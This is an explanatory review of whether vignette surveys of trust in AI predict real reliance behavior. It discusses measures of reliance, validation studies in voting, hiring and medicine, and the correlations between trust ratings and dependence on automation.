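# Do vignette studies of trust in AI predict real reliance behavior?

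## What is a vignette study of trust in AI, and what would it mean for one to predict reliance?

In a vignette study, people read a short description of a situation and say how they would respond to it. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), the situation usually involves a system that gives advice or makes decisions. Participants rate how much they would trust the system, or choose between it and a human. Researchers usually vary some details of the text at random across participants so that they can attribute differences in answers to differences in wording, a design also called a factorial survey. Participants do not use the system, which often does not exist.

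Many claims about human trust in AI rest on vignette studies. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems usually also need to know whether users will follow a system's advice when they receive it, and whether they will keep following it when it is wrong. How well survey answers predict this behavior depends on what one means by "trust", "behavior" and, above all, "predict", which can mean at least four different things.

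### What participants read and answer

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, presented ten scenarios to nationally representative samples in six countries. In each scenario, the participant chose whether a human or an algorithm should make a decision, typically one involving a serious risk. The baseline version gave no information about the human or the algorithm. Three other versions briefly described the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both.

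In every country a strong majority chose the human, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion (the reverse is algorithm appreciation). Describing the human's expertise increased that majority by three percentage points, describing the algorithm's data reduced it by eleven, and giving both descriptions reduced it by eight, the sum of the separate effects. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that information alone has relatively little effect. Past experience with algorithms was associated with larger differences. People whose experience had been good preferred the human when they had not read about the algorithm's data, but preferred the algorithm when they had.

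Kaiser and colleagues checked these results with three kinds of regression and with random forests, a machine-learning method. These checks guard against statistical artifacts, but they don't show how the same people would use an algorithm's recommendation, because nobody in the survey received one.

Other vignette studies use different designs. *Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022), for example, covered decisions with very different stakes. According to the University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions*, about 4,000 people each considered one of four decisions: whether they would get a coffee-shop gift card worth $10 to $20, be found liable for a traffic offense, receive a bank loan, or enter a clinical trial for a disease they had. They also read how accurate the decision-maker was, how long it took and what it cost. These respondents tended to prefer the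 algorithm.

*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* shows more clearly how random variation helps isolate the effect of a single attribute. Each respondent judged 20 profiles of decision-makers, and the researchers drew the performance figures for humans and algorithms from the same distributions. Respondents were still 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human in a crime scenario and 4.3 points more likely in a loan scenario. Performance cannot explain these gaps, because the humans and algorithms performed equally well on average.

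Vignette studies also differ in their samples and answer formats. In *A race to belief* (2025), 102 psychology and nursing students in Colombia read 30 vignettes and moved a slider between an AI and a human adviser. The AI was always on the left and the human on the right, so a habit of moving sliders one way would look like a preference for one adviser.

One good reason to use vignettes is that they are cheap and fast. The crime scenario alone yielded 31,340 judgments from 1,567 people. By contrast, in *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had medical doctors diagnose 30 cases each with an AI adviser. They recruited 20 doctors per condition and had to leave out a version with an overconfident AI because they could not find enough doctors. Vignettes also give researchers control, since they can change one sentence and hold the rest fixed, whereas two real products differ in many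 ways. Srinivasan and Thomason got similar control by simulating their AI, but they had to build the task. Researchers can also use vignettes to study systems that nobody has built yet or that would be unethical to test. For example, no review board would let a researcher have an algorithm allocate places in a clinical trial just to study patients' reactions.

### Trust, intention to rely, and reliance

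Most of this literature uses the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004): "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Because an attitude is a psychological state, researchers measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is the behavior of following a system's output or handing it a task, which an observer can record directly. The older literature on automation often calls reliance "dependence".

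The intention to rely, which is what people say they would do, lies between trust as an attitude and actual reliance. *Trust Us*, a theoretical paper, traces some of the field's confusion to its two most-cited definitions of trust. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) treat it as an intention. In the paper's model, people form an intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. Someone may think highly of a translation app and still refuse to rely on its translation when signing a contract.

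People can also intend to rely on an AI and then not do so. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors besides trust that affect reliance, and they describe the link between attitude and behavior as probabilistic. (XAI is explainable AI, research on systems that give reasons for their output.) Trust ratings and reliance rise together in some experiments, including Srinivasan and Thomason's, but this is a finding about particular tasks and does not follow from the definitions.

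Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but still turned to AI, because asking an expert meant risking embarrassment or looking incompetent. Their reliance was self-reported, which is weaker evidence than a log of actual use, but the explanation is plausible. A questionnaire about trust alone would have led to the wrong prediction about which source they used.

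Published work does not always distinguish trust from reliance. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that measured different things and called both trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with a machine's prediction, while Cheng and colleagues gave people a survey scale. Irlenbusch (2026), an economist, merges the terms on purpose in *Human Trust in AI*, using "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. The word "trust" in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to what its researchers measured.

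Kaiser and colleagues asked participants which decision-maker they preferred, which is closest to measuring an intention to rely. But many vignettes question someone who would not be the one relying on the algorithm. Bambauer and Risch cast the respondent as the person whom the decision affects, such as a loan applicant. In a real bank, the applicant seldom picks the decision-maker. The bank does, and a loan officer then relies on the algorithm or overrides it. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) raise a similar case. People answering a survey might want human judgment in the security screening of travelers, but Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether an official with an accurate algorithm would decline to use it. The public's answer may matter a great deal for whether such a program is legitimate, but it is not a good forecast of the official's behavior, because the respondents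 are not the ones who would use the algorithm.

### A ladder of measures

Researchers have several ways of finding out about trust and reliance, and one can arrange them by how close each comes to ordinary use.

1. A rating scale. People report an attitude, for example on the 12-item scale for trust in automation by Jian and colleagues. The result is a measure of trust.
2. A hypothetical choice. People say what they would do or whom they would choose, as in the six-country survey. The result is a measure of intention to rely.
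3. Advice-taking without stakes. People do a real task, receive real advice and may change their answer, but nothing depends on getting it right. This is reliance, on a small scale.
4. Incentivized advice-taking. The task is the same, and accuracy changes what participants earn. Srinivasan and Thomason paid ten cents for each correct final answer on top of a fixed fee.
5. Records of use at work. A deployed system's logs show which recommendations its users accepted and which they overrode.

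Some studies measure both stated trust and behavior. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants said how much they trusted an AI system and whether its information was correct, then played a trust game with it. Each player got 100 points, convertible into money, and sent any number *x* of them to the AI. The researchers tripled the amount, the AI returned *y*, and the player finished with 100 − *x* + *y*. Choosing *x* is behavior with money at stake, but it tests something different from the ratings. Players knew that the AI aimed to maximize its own points, so *x* reflects a guess about whether a self-interested player will share, while one of the rating questions was about the accuracy of information. If *x* and the ratings disagreed, that alone would not show that people misreport their trust.

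Studies higher on the ladder have more ecological validity, meaning that their tasks, stakes and participants more closely match the setting they are meant to inform. The gains are uneven, though. Ten cents is a real stake, but a much smaller one than a patient's safety. Participants on the middle rungs are also mostly novices. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and novices took part in 20 of them. A vignette study could therefore predict reliance in the laboratory but not in the workplace.

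Workplace records have limitations too. Irlenbusch points out that field estimates may depend on the particular organization, task or platform, and on who chose to use the AI. A clerk may also accept every recommendation because a supervisor requires it. This is reliance, but we shouldn't expect a questionnaire about the clerk's trust to predict it.

### Putting a number on reliance

For numerical judgments, the usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice.

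$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and settles on 120. The weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. People sometimes overshoot the advice or move away from it. A final estimate of 150 would give 1.25 and one of 90 would give −0.25, and researchers commonly cut these values to 1 and 0. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero, so researchers exclude the case.

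Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the measure with a simple task. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. An accurate final guess entered them in a raffle for $10. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward advice on average, although a person advised by one randomly selected individual would generally do best by going half way. So giving little weight to an AI's advice need not reflect any feeling about AI, because people also discount advice from other people.

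Many decisions have no midpoint: a doctor diagnoses bronchitis or something else. For these, Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and they computed three fractions. The switch rate is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, which they counted as the share of AI-wrong cases in which the person switches. Under-reliance is rejecting correct AI output, counted as the share of AI-correct cases in which the person does not switch. Here is an invented set of 80 disagreements:

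| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 36 | 44 | 80 |

The switch rate is 36/80, or 45 percent. Over-reliance is 6/30, or 20 percent, and under-reliance is 20/50, or 40 percent.

Because the switch rate counts only disagreements, it isolates cases in which the AI changed a person's mind, unlike overall agreement with the AI. If these 80 cases came from a set of 200, and in the other 120 the person agreed with the AI from the start and kept that answer, the final answer would match the AI's in 156 cases. The same data would give 78 percent agreement with the AI and a 45 percent switch rate.

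Vignettes also usually lack the inputs these formulas need. Weight of advice requires a first estimate, which a reader of a vignette has usually not made. Over-reliance and under-reliance require a right answer, which a described situation seldom has. A hypothetical choice can at best be compared with a switch rate or a rate of use. A rating of five on a seven-point scale has no natural counterpart, because nobody knows what switch rate it should correspond to. Rating scales can still predict that one group will rely on AI more than another, or that people will rely on one design more than another.

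### Four meanings of "predict"

A vignette study might predict the level of reliance, so that if 40 percent of participants say they would follow the system, about 40 percent of people actually do. It might predict the direction of a treatment's effect, so that a change that raises stated willingness, such as adding an explanation, also raises actual use. It might predict which people rely more, such as the young or the experienced. Or it might predict which tasks or designs get more reliance, even if it gets the absolute levels wrong.

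An invented example shows how these differ. A hospital group plans to introduce an AI tool that checks prescriptions. It sends its pharmacists a vignette in which the tool disagrees with them and asks whether they would go with the tool. Half the pharmacists also read how accurate the tool is. Half are junior and half senior, and half the vignettes concern drug interactions and half concern doses. A year later the tool is in use, and a random half of the pharmacists see the accuracy figure on screen. The group calculates switch rates from its records. The cases are spread evenly over all these groups.

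| Meaning of "predict" | Would go with the tool (vignette) | Switch rate (records) | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reliance | 38% | 74% | No |
| Direction of a treatment's effect | 30% without accuracy figure, 46% with it | 70% without, 78% with | Yes, but the effect is half as large |
| Which people rely more | Juniors 43%, seniors 33% | Juniors 69%, seniors 79% | No, the order is reversed |
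| Which tasks get more reliance | Interactions 44%, doses 32% | Interactions 80%, doses 68% | Yes |

The survey would have helped a designer decide correctly whether to display the accuracy figure, but a manager who used its 38 percent to plan how many prescriptions pharmacists would re-check by hand would have been badly wrong.

Simple algebra explains the pattern. Write *s* for the share who say they would rely, *r* for the share who do, and *b* for the gap *r* − *s*. Economists call a gap between stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. The difference between two groups in the survey is

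$$s_1 - s_2 = (r_1 - r_2) - (b_1 - b_2)$$

If the gap between reported and actual reliance is the same for both groups, the survey gets the difference between them right even if it gets both levels wrong. This is true of the two tasks, where the gap is 36 points for each. The gap is 40 points without the accuracy figure and 32 points with it, so the survey gets the size of the figure's effect wrong but its direction right. Among the pharmacists, the gap is 26 points for juniors and 46 for seniors, perhaps because seniors like to think of themselves as independent. That 20-point difference in misreporting is larger than the true difference of 10 points, so the survey reverses the ranking.

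Surveys can also differ on how many people choose an algorithm while agreeing on how information changes that choice. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) reports a pilot with the same four information conditions as the later six-country survey. Without information, the pilot's participants split about evenly between human and algorithm, whereas a strong majority in the later survey chose the human. In both, facts about the human's background helped the human, facts about the algorithm's data helped the algorithm by more, and the combination favored the algorithm. Sunstein and Reisch called their findings highly preliminary, and different samples or scenarios may account for the different starting points. The repeated directions show that this pattern in survey answers is stable, but they are not yet evidence that behavior would move the same way.

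Sunstein and Gaffe leave open whether *b*, the difference between hypothetical and actual use of algorithms, is the same across all situations or appears mainly in identifiable types of situation. If it were uniform, researchers could measure it once, correct the level in every later survey, and trust comparisons between tasks without correction. If it varies from one kind of task to another, surveys may also rank the tasks incorrectly.

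## How well do vignettes predict behaviour in fields where both have been measured?

Outside AI, researchers have compared stated and actual choices in voting, hiring and medicine by giving people a vignette and also observing them, or people like them, in nearly the same situation. The gap varies widely. Employers in one American city overstated their willingness to hire by 45 percentage points or more, while American doctors slightly understated how well they treat patients.

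Few studies have compared vignette responses with actual behavior. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) cite a review of 441 factorial surveys, 45 percent of which aimed to approximate actual behavior, but name only ten earlier validation studies. In four of these, stated and actual behavior diverged badly. In the other six, the two agreed better, though mainly on relative effects and not always on levels.

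### Votes on citizenship in Switzerland

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by referendum whether individual immigrants became citizens. Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of the applicant (age, sex, origin, education, language skills, integration) and then voted by secret ballot. The leaflet was in effect a vignette, but the votes decided real applications. Researchers know what information the voters had, so they can estimate how much each attribute mattered, which is rarely possible for real decisions.

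Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used these votes as a benchmark. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, gave each of them ten decisions about invented applicants, and randomly assigned them to one of five formats. One group read a paragraph about a single applicant, the classic vignette, and another read two such paragraphs and judged both applicants. Two groups saw a table of attributes resembling a CV, which researchers call a conjoint design, for either one applicant or two side by side. The fifth group saw two tables and had to pick one applicant.

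In the real referendums, origin mattered most by far. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by about three points, and sex and age hardly mattered. The paired table reproduced this pattern closely. Across 21 attribute effects, its estimates differed from the real effects by two points on average and nine at most.

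The paired table did much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. It implied that voters would reject about 21 percent of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37 percent.

The single vignette's mean error was also small, at four points, but most of the 21 real effects were close to zero, and even a survey that detected nothing would get those roughly right. Origin was the one attribute with a large effect, and Hainmueller and colleagues could not distinguish the single vignette's estimate of it from zero. The single vignette was also worse at ranking applicants. Its predictions correlate at 0.26 with the share of votes against each applicant, compared with 0.44 for the paired table and 0.58 for predictions from the real voting data. This is a problem for survey researchers, because the single vignette most resembles the leaflets and is probably the most common format in the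 social sciences.

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that many respondents were not trying very hard. Of those who read single vignettes, 72 percent accepted all ten applicants, compared with 56 percent of those who saw paired tables. Some of these people may sincerely have wanted to accept everyone. The researchers assigned formats at random, however, so the difference of 16 points comes from the format and not from the respondents' opinions. Blanket acceptance also shrinks every effect mechanically. If a share *a* of respondents accept everybody and the rest penalize an attribute by *e* points, the survey shows a penalty of only

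$$(1 - a)\,e$$

If the respondents who discriminate between applicants apply a 30-point penalty, the survey would show a penalty of about 13 points when 56 percent of respondents accept everybody and about 8 points when 72 percent do. Respondents given paired formats spent about 60 percent more time on the decisions but were no more likely to complain about the survey's length or difficulty.

The choice of respondents mattered even more than the format. For the main analysis, Hainmueller and colleagues kept only respondents aged 30 or over who reported having voted in such referendums, and so had made this kind of decision before. They then gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a Zurich university. This sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants and a ten-point penalty for Germans, and 14 of its 21 effects differed significantly from those in the real votes.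 The university survey alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about what drove the votes.

### What employers say and whom they call

The best-known case against vignettes comes from Milwaukee. Devah Pager sent pairs of young men with matched, fictitious résumés to apply for 350 entry-level jobs, and one man in each pair was randomly assigned a felony drug conviction. Several months later, according to Princeton's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, the same employers were asked in a telephone survey how likely they were to hire an applicant with such a conviction. In the comparison Pager and Lincoln Quillian published in 2005, 62 percent said "somewhat likely" or "very likely", but employers had called back only 17 percent of the white applicants with a record and 5 percent of the black ones.

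The gap between employers' survey answers and their callbacks overstates their hypocrisy. Employers called back only 34 percent of white applicants without a record and 14 percent of black ones, so their stated willingness to hire a man with a conviction was far above the callback rate even for men who had none. The survey described one applicant in isolation, while each real employer also had an equally qualified rival to consider, and probably many others. Employers are more likely to say they would hire someone than to call that person ahead of other applicants. The results on race are harder to explain this way. Employers expressed about the same willingness whether the survey described a white or a black man, but they called white applicants with a record more than three times as often as black applicants with a record.

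Pager and Quillian also tested whether the more willing employers were the ones who called applicants back, which is the third meaning of "predict". The correlation was 0.012. Many researchers have since cited this result as proof that survey answers are unrelated to behavior, but Brauer, Day and Hammond show in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All* that the sample was too small to support that conclusion. Only 156 employers appear in both datasets, and they made 11 callbacks to applicants with a record. Depending on how one groups the survey answers, a study of this size would have had a 22 to 66 percent chance of detecting even a strong link. Using Pager and Quillian's grouping, Brauer and colleagues estimate that the difference in callback rates between willing and unwilling employers lies between −9 and +8 points. Because callbacks were so rare, 8 points would already be a strong link.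 The Milwaukee data show that the survey got the level wrong and missed the effect of race, but they provide little evidence on whether it ranked employers correctly.

Earlier meta-analyses, which Brauer and colleagues use as benchmarks, put the average correlation between attitudes and behavior at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Attitudes therefore account for about 16 to 25 percent of the variation in behavior, which is useful for comparing groups but poor for predicting what one person will do. Forster and Neugebauer mention two reasons the correlation is not higher: people do not fully control what they end up doing, and they find it hard to forecast their own behavior in a given situation.

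Forster and Neugebauer tried to remove the obvious flaws of the Milwaukee comparison. They sent fictitious applications to 3,002 German firms advertising apprenticeships, one each, and recorded whether the firm invited the applicant to an interview or test. Eight weeks later they asked the same firms to take an online survey, without mentioning the earlier application. Recruiters at 480 firms completed it. Each recruiter saw eight applicants, each with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate on one screen, and decided whom to invite after seeing all eight. The format was realistic, and 94 percent of these recruiters took part in real hiring decisions, so the task was familiar to them.

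The overall invitation rates were close, at 59 percent in the survey and 54 percent in reality. That match is partly luck, because the survey also included weaker applicants, with a lower school certificate, whom the researchers had not sent to real firms. The gap for comparable applicants would probably be wider.

The effects in the survey did not match those in real hiring. A Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by seven points but made no difference in the survey. Recruiters might hide ethnic discrimination because it is illegal, so Forster and Neugebauer also varied a less sensitive trait, whether the applicant had started college and dropped out. Dropouts did 2.8 points better than others in reality, which could be chance, and five points worse in the survey. The researchers also looked separately at recruiters who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering,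 those who took longer over each applicant, and those who said they took surveys seriously. None of these groups' survey answers came closer to the real pattern.

They also restricted the field data to the firms that had answered the survey, and the match did not improve. But this check is weak because it leaves only 480 real applications. The standard error on the effect of a Turkish name is then about 4.5 points, too large to estimate an effect of seven points precisely.

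Pickett (2025) rejects the whole comparison as invalid because the two experiments differed in the applicants' names, photographs and background stories, among other things. Recruiters in the survey also knew that the applicants were invented. Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that matching every attribute exactly would not have solved the problem, because real applicants compete against a pool that no survey can reproduce. This is a fair defense, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from recruiters misreporting and how much from the missing competition. The distinction matters less for forecasting, because a vignette about a decision that nobody has yet faced will differ from the real decision in the same way, and its writer has no field experiment to show where.

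### Doctors with real and described patients

In medicine, the benchmark is a standardized patient, a trained actor who visits a clinic unannounced with a rehearsed illness and records what the doctor does. Researchers can give doctors a vignette of the same case. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports a trial with 20 physicians at two American veterans' hospitals, each of whom handled eight cases. Measured by the share of recommended steps they took, the doctors scored 76 percent with the actors, 71 percent in the vignettes and 66 percent according to the medical records of the actors' visits.

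A larger study by John Peabody's team, described in UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), found almost the same pattern. The 116 physicians at four sites scored 73 percent with the actors, 68 percent on the vignettes and 63 percent from the records. For preventive care alone, *An evaluation of Vignettes for predicting variation* reports 57, 54 and 46 percent. In the earlier trial, vignette scores also varied in the expected directions between sites and levels of training, which is relevant to the third meaning of "predict", at least for groups of doctors.

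The vignettes were more accurate than the records, even though the records came from actual visits. Records contain only what the doctor wrote down, and Peabody's team found in separate work that they were inaccurate about the diagnosis 43 percent of the time. So a workplace log, though it ranks highest among the measures, can be a worse guide to behavior than a good vignette if it leaves out much of what people do.

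Doctors in rural China managed suspected tuberculosis much better in vignettes than in practice. Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, sent actors presenting a lasting cough and fever, the classic signs of tuberculosis, to village clinics, township health centers and county hospitals. Doctors managed 41 percent of 274 visits correctly, meaning they at least referred the patient or recommended a chest X-ray or sputum test. They prescribed antibiotics unrelated to tuberculosis in 61 percent of visits. When doctors from the sample later met the same case as a vignette, correct management was 45 percentage points higher and antibiotic prescriptions were 24 points lower. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports a larger gap in Delhi, where doctors were 62 points more likely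 to recommend an X-ray or sputum test in the vignette than in the clinic.

*Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes this "know-do gap" as a regularity in most studies that have looked for it. Advance warning does not seem to explain why the American doctors did well. According to UCSF, researchers had told them that actors might visit within the year, but the doctors studied by Sylvia and colleagues had also consented to such visits. The scoring explains some of the difference, since the American studies averaged over many small steps and the Chinese one measured whether the doctor took any of three decisive ones.

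The rest of the gap probably arises because giving the right care is harder in a clinic than in a vignette. In the Chinese vignette, one researcher played a patient who would answer any question and comply with any instruction, so a doctor could order an X-ray just by asking for it. In a clinic, an X-ray takes time and may mean sending the patient elsewhere. Sylvia and colleagues also mention concerns in China about doctors' incentives to sell drugs. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* says that vignettes measure doctors' knowledge well but their behaviour much less well, and it raises particular concern about practitioners who work alone with little oversight.

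### What separates the successes from the failures

Sorting the results by the meanings of "predict" shows how little success in one sense implies success in another.

| Comparison | Level | Effects of varied details | Which people or cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss votes, paired table | Too few rejections | Close | Ranks applicants fairly well |
| Swiss votes, single vignette | Too few rejections | Misses the effect of origin | Ranks applicants poorly |
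| Milwaukee employers | Far too willing | Misses the effect of race | Too few callbacks to tell |
| German recruiters | Close | Wrong for name and for college | Not tested |
| American doctors | Slightly too low | Not tested | Expected differences between groups |
| Rural Chinese doctors | Far too high | Not tested | Not tested |

The best Swiss survey got the effects right but the overall level wrong, and the German one did the reverse. A survey's comparisons can therefore be wrong even when its headline percentage matches real behaviour. For example, the overall rate of stated use in an AI survey could match a company's adoption rate even if the survey was wrong about which features drive adoption.

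Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior*, offer a general explanation based on 16 validation studies, which they classify by how strong the social norms around the behavior are and how costly the behavior is. Where costs are low or norms are weak, vignettes often identify what drives behavior, although they overstate how common it is. Where costs are high and norms are strong, as with discrimination in hiring or companies' compliance with regulations, vignettes misrepresent both the rates and the causes. Möller and Petzold devised the scheme after the results were published, so it needs a test on new cases, but it fits most of the evidence here. Swiss voters could reject an applicant in secret and at no cost, whereas German firms must spend staff time on an interview and would find it embarrassing to admit to discrimination. The German result on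 college dropouts fits less well, since there is no strong norm about them.

The evidence on other plausible conditions is mixed. Experience with the decision seems to help, since the Zurich university sample did badly, but it is not enough, because the German recruiters were experienced too. Superficial realism did not improve the predictions of the Swiss single vignette. Attention helped a great deal in Switzerland, where most respondents accepted everybody in every format without a forced choice, but it did not help in Germany.

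A typical vignette about trust in AI does fairly well on social pressure, since no law or strong norm forbids people to prefer a human or an algorithm, although doctors or judges may feel that they ought not to defer to a machine. It often does badly on format. Bambauer and Risch gave each respondent a single decision, much like the weakest Swiss design. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* had each respondent judge many profiles, which is closer to the stronger Swiss designs.

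A bigger problem is that many AI vignette studies survey people who will not use the system, so their samples resemble the Zurich students more than the Swiss voters. Even future users, such as loan officers, could only guess at the behavior of a system that does not exist yet.

The effort and risk of overruling an AI may matter most. In a vignette, following the AI and overruling it each take one click. At work, following is usually easier, because overruling means checking the case, perhaps writing a justification, and taking the blame if the AI was right. The rural doctors named the right test when it took no effort, but often skipped it when it did. If users of AI behave similarly, surveys will overstate how often people check a system's output before accepting it. The error would be largest among busy users with little supervision, whose reliance an overseer most needs to know about.

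## Do people who report more trust in an AI rely on it more?

People who report more trust in an AI rely on it only slightly more than people who report less. The link looks stronger when studies follow the same person from case to case, though the largest figures exaggerate it. A survey that people answer before they have used a system can only compare different people.

### Comparing one person with another

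Most of the evidence comes from research on automation, such as alarms, diagnostic aids and self-driving functions. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that asked people how much they trusted a system and recorded how much they depended on it. They describe the average correlation between the two across people as "quite low".

Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier version of the review, with the numbers. It found 14 articles that combined any kind of trust questionnaire with a behavioral measure. The behavior could be switching the automation on, acting on its alarms, or taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all was well. The mean correlation was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Individual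 results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

The lowest and highest correlations, −0.23 and 0.71, come from experiments with only 18 and six people. One paper by Chien and colleagues has far more influence because it supplies five of the 25 correlations and about half of the summed sample sizes. Patton also gives the average as 0.13 in the discussion. A simple average of the 25 listed correlations is 0.15, and weighting them by sample size gives 0.16, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Selective reporting could matter more. One pair of researchers gave a figure for their significant correlation but not for their non-significant one. If others left out non-significant correlations without mentioning them, the true average is lower.

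Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarize the published review as finding no significant correlation across people. That is plausible given a mean correlation of 0.15 with this much scatter.

A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2 percent of the variation in dependence (0.15² = 0.0225). One can also pick two people at random and ask how often the more trusting one relies more. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the probability is

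$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For *r* = 0.15 this is 55 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. The expected difference in behavior is also small. If switch rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, someone whose trust is one standard deviation above average should switch three percentage points more often than average.

Some of this weakness is due to noisy measurement. Psychologists define the reliability of a measure as the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. (The automation literature also uses "reliability" for how often a system is right, which this section calls accuracy.) Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together estimates what perfect measures would show:

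$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{trust}} \times R_{\text{reliance}}}}$$

Trust questionnaires often have reliabilities of 0.8 or more, but measures of behavior can be much less reliable. Suppose people's true switch rates average 45 percent with a standard deviation of 14 points, and the experiment observes each person in 12 disagreements with the system. Chance alone then adds about another 14 points of spread, so about half the variation in the measured rates is noise and their reliability is about 0.5. Correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the correlation of 0.15 to 0.15/√(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.24.

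These reliabilities are only illustrative, and the full correction overstates how well a questionnaire can predict reliance, because any prediction has to use the questionnaire's noisy scores. Correcting only for noise in the behavior gives 0.15/√0.5, or about 0.21.

The relationship is much stronger in some experiments. Pharmer and colleagues had psychology students steer a simulated ship past another vessel with advice from an imperfect aid. After 40 encounters, the students rated how much they trusted the aid. Trust correlated with following the advice at 0.45 among the 72 students in the first experiment, which Patton's average already includes. In the second, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 for those who saw confidence ratings for the aid's advice and 0.67 for those who did not.

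| Correlation | Variation in reliance that trust accounts for | Chance that the more trusting of two people relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Patton's average) | 2% | 55% |
| 0.24 (the same, corrected for noise) | 6% | 58% |
| 0.45 (first ship experiment) | 20% | 65% |
| 0.67 (second ship experiment, no confidence display) | 45% | 73% |

Pharmer and colleagues still consider these correlations fairly low because most of the variation remains unexplained. The timing of the question may also have raised them. The students rated their trust when they already knew how often they had followed the aid, and someone who has followed it 35 times has a reason to say they trust it. People surveyed before using a system have no past use of it to base their answers on.

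Patton found a somewhat stronger link between trust and visual monitoring, meaning how often or how long people look at what the automation is doing. The average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted more watched less, and Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral indicator of trust. But that average combines three correlations from two studies with 35 and six participants, and none of the three is distinguishable from zero at those sample sizes. Patton also left out a study in which participants had to click to see more information, arguing that clicking takes more effort than glancing. People who trusted more looked more often in that study, and including it weakens the average correlation to −0.14.

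### Comparing one system with another

In the experiments Patton reviewed that varied the automation's accuracy, trust and dependence both rose as accuracy improved, but too few of the papers reported the statistics needed to say by how much. The published review, however, reports that higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. According to Pharmer and colleagues, this compares effect sizes, which divide a change by the spread of the scores.

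So trust ratings can correctly show that people will rely more on a better system but exaggerate how much more. Some of the exaggeration may be statistical, since noise widens the spread of scores, which shrinks the effect size. With the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 used above, a true ratio of about 1.6 between the effects on trust and reliance would look like 2.

The opposite can also happen. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 online participants judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, when the true split was 51 to 49. Participants then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 pictures, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

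Participants rated their trust every ten pictures, and the ratings stayed flat in both groups. Their switch rates drifted in the same direction as the aid's accuracy. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant on its own. Holland and colleagues suggest that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance, and they may also have lacked the feedback to judge the aid's. Even if they didn't notice the aid improving, they could have switched more often because more of its disagreements concerned pictures they were unsure about. An accurate aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, and they are probably wrong most often on those pictures.

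### Following the same person from case to case

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, participants learned the right answer after each case and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. To compare each rating with what the person did in the next case, the researchers pooled participants' disagreements with the AI, sorted them into bins by the latest trust rating, and calculated the switch rate in each bin.

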